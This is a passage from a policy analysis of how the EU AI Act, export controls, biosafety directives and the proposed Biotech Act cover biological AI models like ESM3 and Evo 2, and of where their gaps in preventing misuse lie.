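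Hopkins replies that the strictest duties would apply only to the most powerful models and that the Act exempts research. This is a fair answer for a university model that nobody uses commercially, but less so for a small biotechnology company, which might have to pay for outside evaluations and security designed for the largest AI companies. The research exemption also limits what broader coverage could achieve. Ruiz Serra and colleagues conclude that it leaves models used for scientific research largely outside the Act in practice. A non-profit developer might also argue that it never placed its model on the market, because the Act defines that as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the developer charges for the model.

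Voluntary safeguards fill little of the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, fewer than 3 percent of the biological models in its dataset have any safeguards, although the most capable models, such as ESM3, tend to have more.

The Act does cover one important use of these tools, which is their use by general-purpose AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes agents that combine a general-purpose model with planning, memory and outside tools. If such an agent can run a protein-design model for its user, the general-purpose model's provider has to consider what the two models can do together, because the Code requires tests that match a model's expected use, including its tools. This covers a chatbot that gives a novice access to specialist software, but not an expert who runs Evo 2 directly.

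Models that start as chatbots and later specialise in biology fall between the two groups. Under the Guidelines, further training by the same provider is part of the original model's lifecycle, so the original duties continue. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a different company that adapts the model usually takes on the duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. A biotechnology firm could therefore add considerable biological capability to someone else's model without becoming its provider.

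### What could the EU change?

Qureshi and colleagues report that Moulange, Nelson and Wünn concluded in January 2025, before the Guidelines appeared, that the Act does not easily accommodate specialised models. The remedies now under discussion differ mainly in how quickly they could be put in place and how much legal force they would have.

Designation would be the quickest route, but the Commission would first have to find that ESM3 is general-purpose under Article 3(63) and then place it in the systemic-risk class. The provider could ask for a reassessment after six months and could challenge the decision in court, citing the Commission's own Guidelines. Hopkins prefers general guidance because case-by-case decisions could treat similar models differently and miss models that nobody brings to the AI Office's attention.

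The Commission can revise the Guidelines without new legislation. Qureshi and colleagues suggest dropping the language requirement, making an exception to it, or adding a test for models that perform many tasks within one field. The last option looks best. A test of breadth within biology could cover the open version of ESM3 whatever its training compute, while dropping the requirement would still leave that model out and would bring in large weather models.

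Revised Guidelines would achieve little for biosecurity on their own. The provider of an open biological model outside the systemic-risk class might only have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, without having to test whether the model could help an attacker. Qureshi and colleagues therefore want the Commission to combine revised Guidelines with systemic-risk designation, which seems the most workable course under the present Act.

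An amendment would be slower but firmer. It could let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose, though it would need a new measure of danger to replace the comparison with leading general-purpose models. The United States once tried a simpler approach. Peppin et al. note that an executive order, since rescinded, set a lower compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold would have covered the largest version of ESM3 but probably not the open one. Qureshi and colleagues also mention export control and the proposed Biotech Act as possible remedies outside the AI Act.

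None of these changes would immediately affect ESM3 or Evo 2. Both came out before August 2025, so the later deadline of August 2027 would probably apply to them.

A shortage of tests would also hamper wider coverage. A Joint Research Centre study of 480 models, announced in *Biological AI models* (August 2026), found that the AI Act presupposes ways of evaluating biological models that do not yet exist. None of the models had completed an assessment of both its scientific maturity and its readiness for use. The developers of nearly half disclosed neither parameters nor training code, which may make misuse harder but also prevents outsiders from checking the models. Safeguards are also difficult to design, because even experts may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence without specialised tools, which are often the same kind of model that produced it.

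Ruiz Serra and colleagues advise the Commission to consider an independent scientific group on biosecurity risks, the maturity of biological models and the tools for assessing them. They also want benchmarks that account for safety monitoring and access controls, and separate regulatory paths for research tools, medical software and models that serve as both. Their study is not the Commission's official position, and most of it concerns readiness for clinical and industrial use. It doesn't recommend treating biological models as general-purpose. Its advice would still matter under any of the remedies, because a provider the Commission designated today would have no agreed method for the assessment the Act requires.

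## How do the AI rules fit with EU export control and biosecurity law?

The AI Act overlaps very little with the EU's laws on biological materials. It regulates AI models, while those laws cover what an attacker would need after using one, such as pathogens, equipment, synthetic DNA and a laboratory. The gaps between these laws matter more than the overlap. For example, no EU law yet requires companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, although the Commission proposed one in December 2025.

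### What the Dual-Use Regulation controls

The Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821) requires exporters to get a licence before they send certain goods, software or technology out of the EU. These are dual-use items, meaning that they have both civil and military uses. National authorities issue the licences. Annex I lists the items, and its biological entries largely follow the lists of the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls. The main entries cover:

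- human, animal and plant pathogens, and toxins (1C351 and 1C354);
- genetic elements and genetically modified organisms, including DNA that someone has made chemically (1C353);
- equipment such as fermenters, high-containment facilities and automated machines that make long stretches of DNA (2B352).

An update that took effect in November 2025 added peptide synthesisers, which make short chains of amino acids.

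The list also covers related "technology", which means the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use the listed goods. Sending this information electronically or making it available online to people outside the EU counts as export. A researcher in Munich may therefore need a licence to let a colleague in Boston open a controlled file.

Export controls exempt information already in the public domain and basic scientific research, but the scope of these exemptions can be uncertain. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending an American journal a paper on how bird flu might spread between mammals. He applied under protest. In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government, finding that the work had a practical aim and so was not basic research. An appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds,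 which left open whether the work was exempt.

Article 4 is a catch-all for items not on the list. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities warn that an item may be intended for use in connection with biological weapons. An exporter who knows that an item is intended for such use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. Neither rule applies just because misuse is possible.

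Most dual-use items can move freely within the EU. The exceptions are in Annex IV, a short list that includes two toxins but none of the listed viruses or bacteria. A licence may therefore be needed to send a dangerous genetic element from Germany to Brazil, but not to France.

### Does the export list cover AI models?

Annex I has no entry for the parameters of an AI model or for biological design software in general. The closest entry covers software that runs automated DNA synthesisers and can turn digital sequence data into working genetic elements. ESM3 and Evo 2 propose sequences but do not operate a machine, so the entry probably does not cover them. It might cover a similar model that a manufacturer built into a synthesiser's control software.

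A lawyer could also argue that a model's parameters are controlled technology because they store information about listed pathogens. This argument fits the definition poorly, since parameters are billions of numbers and no identifiable part of them is "specific information" about a pathogen. The argument is stronger for a model's answers. If a European company's chatbot gave a user outside the EU unpublished information about producing a listed pathogen, the company might have exported technology without a licence. Much of the information a chatbot can provide is in the public domain, but it is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a model combines scattered public facts into something new.

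The catch-all could apply to any AI model, because it covers software and technology of every kind. The authorities could use it if a European developer planned to sell a model to a foreign laboratory that they suspected of weapons work. It is of little use when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, because there is no particular customer to investigate.

Adding biological models to Annex I would not solve that problem by itself, because the exemption for software in the public domain would still apply. The United States faced the same problem when it introduced export controls on the parameters of the most advanced AI models in January 2025. Those controls did not cover models that anyone could download, and the government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

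### Existing biosafety law

EU biosafety law is mainly about accidents. Directive 2000/54/EC protects workers by sorting biological agents into four risk groups and requiring employers to match containment to the group. Directive 2009/41/EC covers work with genetically modified micro-organisms in closed facilities. Whoever is responsible must assess the risk, notify the national authority and, for the two most dangerous classes of work, wait for its consent before starting. Directive 2001/18/EC governs the release of modified organisms into the environment.

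These laws do more to make legitimate laboratories safe than to find someone who is hiding their work. Some countries, such as Denmark and France, go further and require a licence to hold certain dangerous agents, but there is no EU-wide equivalent.

The EU is now relaxing part of this law through a directive that accompanies the Biotech Act. The Commission proposed lighter risk assessment for some modified micro-organisms and exemptions from the rules on detecting and monitoring them after release. *GM microbes* (2026), by Save Our Seeds, a campaign group that opposes the relaxation, reports that Parliament voted in November 2026 to keep detection and monitoring for all authorised micro-organisms and to narrow the fast-track procedure. Detection could also matter for biosecurity by helping investigators tell an authorised organism from one made illegally.

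### What the Biotech Act would add

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Biotech Act, is mostly about helping the biotechnology industry, but its eighth chapter would create EU-wide rules against the misuse of "biotechnology products of concern", such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens. The Commission argues that "divergent or absent national rules" on screening raise companies' costs, put careful sellers at a disadvantage and weaken prevention.

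In synthesis screening, the seller compares the ordered sequence with known dangerous ones and checks whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group. But suppliers can save money by screening less carefully, and a customer refused by one company can try another.

Under the proposal, sellers would have to check whether buyers have a "legitimate need" and report suspicious transactions. The rules would also cover benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make their own DNA. Otherwise, the buyer of such a machine could avoid screening altogether, because no DNA company would see an order.

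Parliament's two lead negotiators, Vytenis Andriukaitis and Wouter Beke, proposed changes to these definitions in June 2026. *Análisis propuestas de enmiendas de ponentes* (2026), a summary by the Spanish biotechnology industry association AseBio, lists a narrower definition of benchtop equipment, a wider definition of suspicious transactions and a new definition of sequence screening. Preventive and protective purposes would also count as legitimate needs. This should help vaccine and biodefence researchers, who often have to work with the sequences that screening is meant to catch.

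The proposal would also set up a European Health Biotechnology Steering Group, with representatives from the member states and the Commission. Under Article 21, the group would help national authorities exchange information on enforcing the biosecurity rules and on "other emerging biosecurity topics", which is broad enough to include AI models. The AI Office could take part because it belongs to the Commission, but Article 21 does not give it a seat. By contrast, Article 31 requires the European Medicines Agency to agree its guidance on AI in medicines with the Commission, including the AI Office.

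### How far has the Biotech Act got?

The "Biotech Act" package consists of a regulation, which contains the biosecurity rules, and a directive, which deals with modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs. The regulation has moved more slowly, so reports of an agreement on the "Biotech Act" in 2026 can mislead. *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (Peseckyte, 2026) reports that health ministers agreed a common position on the directive on 16 June 2026. The minutes of the Council of the EU (2026) record only a "policy debate" on the regulation, so the Council took no position on synthesis screening that day.

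Biosecurity was a secondary subject in that debate. The Council of the EU's background note for ministers, *European Biotech Act I Regulation* (2026), warned that biotechnology can "lower the barriers to creating biological threats" and supported harmonised controls. But its two questions for ministers were about their national priorities, competitiveness and access to new products.

Parliament's health and industry committees lead on the regulation, and the European Parliament's *Amendments 603* shows that members had tabled at least 857 amendments to the draft report. Parliament adopted its position on the directive in late November, and negotiations with the Council were due to begin on 7 December. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) does not list the regulation among that session's main votes. The screening rules are therefore still a proposal as of early December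 2026, and the final text could differ a good deal from the Commission's.

### One user, four steps

Suppose a person in France asks a chatbot about a pathogen, uses a biological AI model to design a sequence, orders the DNA from a company in Germany and works with it in a laboratory. A different set of rules applies at each step.

| Step | Main EU law | Who has the duty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
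| Consulting a chatbot | AI Act, Article 55, if the model has systemic risk | The model's provider | Yes; from August 2027 for models released before August 2025 |
| Running a biological AI model | Probably no duty under the AI Act to assess biological risk | Nobody, in most cases | No |
| Ordering synthetic DNA | Biotech Act | The DNA company | No, only proposed |
| Working in a laboratory | Directives 2000/54/EC and 2009/41/EC | The employer or person responsible for the work | Yes |

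The Dual-Use Regulation is missing from the table because nothing in this example leaves the EU. If the customer were in Brazil, the German company would need a licence to export a listed genetic element. If the customer were in France and the seller in the United States, EU export law would not apply, because it does not control imports.

The law is weakest at the two middle steps, where a design on a screen becomes physical material. The laboratory rules apply at the last step, even to someone working alone with modified micro-organisms, but a person planning an attack is unlikely to notify the authorities. In practice, those rules would mostly help to prosecute such a person after someone else had raised the alarm.

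No one sees the whole sequence of events. The chatbot's provider may notice worrying questions, and the DNA company may notice a strange order, but each could have an innocent explanation on its own. Under the Code, the provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office. The Steering Group would help national authorities share what they learn about enforcing the biosecurity rules, but Article 21 does not connect that exchange to the AI Office's reports. Linking the two would be difficult because it would mean sharing personal data about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

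### Is there too much overlap?

Industry often complains that EU laws make companies assess the same thing several times. In this area, the Centre for Future Generations' *Submission to the public consultation for the European Biotech Act* comes closest to making that complaint. The think tank's example is AI-run "cell-free" production, which makes proteins from cell extracts in 8 to 10 hours. Medicines law, the rules on modified organisms, the AI Act and manufacturing standards can all apply, but there is "no integrated pathway" for approving the method as a whole. The Centre proposes that regulators assess such a production platform once, so that each later product needs only a check of what is new.

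This proposal is sensible for manufacturers, but it does not show that the AI Act's assessment of biological risk duplicates any other assessment. The Centre's complaint about "duplicated assessments" concerns pharmaceutical, environmental and GMO law, and no prominent critic appears to have made the same complaint about Article 55. A biotechnology firm that only uses a chatbot does not have to assess the model's systemic risks, and the chatbot's provider does not need a biosafety permit to train it. Even a company that both trained a model and ran a laboratory would be assessing different things, because one assessment would cover what the model could help strangers do and the other would cover whether the laboratory was safe.

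The Code likewise treats other EU laws as complementary to it. That is a good reply to the charge of duplication, but responsibility may still be too divided. The AI Office supervises the model, national licensing bodies control exports, and labour, health or environmental authorities oversee laboratories. Few people seem to have raised this concern specifically about AI and biology in the EU, but it is reasonable, because an authority may assume that a case belongs to someone else.

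Classified knowledge poses a similar problem, but no one seems to be raising it in the EU debate. An assessor has to know what works to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. National export authorities can consult their countries' defence and intelligence services, but the AI Office relies on its staff, its contractors and the Scientific Panel.

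The Code lets a provider redact its Model Report where national security law requires it, so the provider doesn't have to break one law to comply with another. But this makes the AI Office's problem worse. If an American company tested its model with secret information from the US government, the Office might learn that the test took place without learning the result. It could ask member states with the right expertise to run their own tests, but they would need access to the model and might not be free to share all their findings either.

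### Where should the controls go?

The case for stronger AI rules is that no check on DNA orders would detect a model's help with planning or laboratory work. Hopkins wants those rules to cover biological models too. So do Qureshi and colleagues, who are also open to the other remedies.

The Commission's proposal focuses more on materials and equipment. Parliament had asked for something similar in a July 2025 resolution, which passed by 494 votes to 83, with 71 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Future of the EU biotechnology and biomanufacturing sector*. The European Parliament's *MEPs' blueprint to strengthen EU biotech and biomanufacturing sectors* reports that members called for responsible access to synthetic biology tools and for the EU to close its biosecurity gaps. A major advantage of synthesis screening is that a DNA company can stop a dangerous order whether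 the customer got the design from a chatbot, Evo 2 or a textbook.

But AI can make DNA screening less effective. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the screening software that DNA companies used. The developers then improved the software, but it still missed some of the redesigned sequences. Screening also doesn't stop an attacker who gets a pathogen by another route.

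Adding biological models to the export control list has fewer supporters than the other options and seems the least promising. It would add little to the catch-all control, and it would not cover open models or misuse inside the EU.

The Centre for Future Generations and four other organisations, including RAND Europe and the biosecurity body IBBIS, argued in *Priorities to uphold European biosecurity in 2025* that the EU must pay more attention to biosecurity as it promotes biotechnology and gives companies more computing power. The Centre's submission on the Biotech Act also calls for oversight of AI throughout its use in manufacturing, and for treating bacteria-infecting viruses, which have medical uses, as dual-use technology.

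Combining the controls makes sense because they fail in different ways. Synthesis screening should probably come first, since it would fill the clearest gap in the worked example and cover designs from models that nobody can withdraw. But its rules would need regular updating, and the companies that write screening software would need access to new biological models to test whether the models' designs can evade screening.
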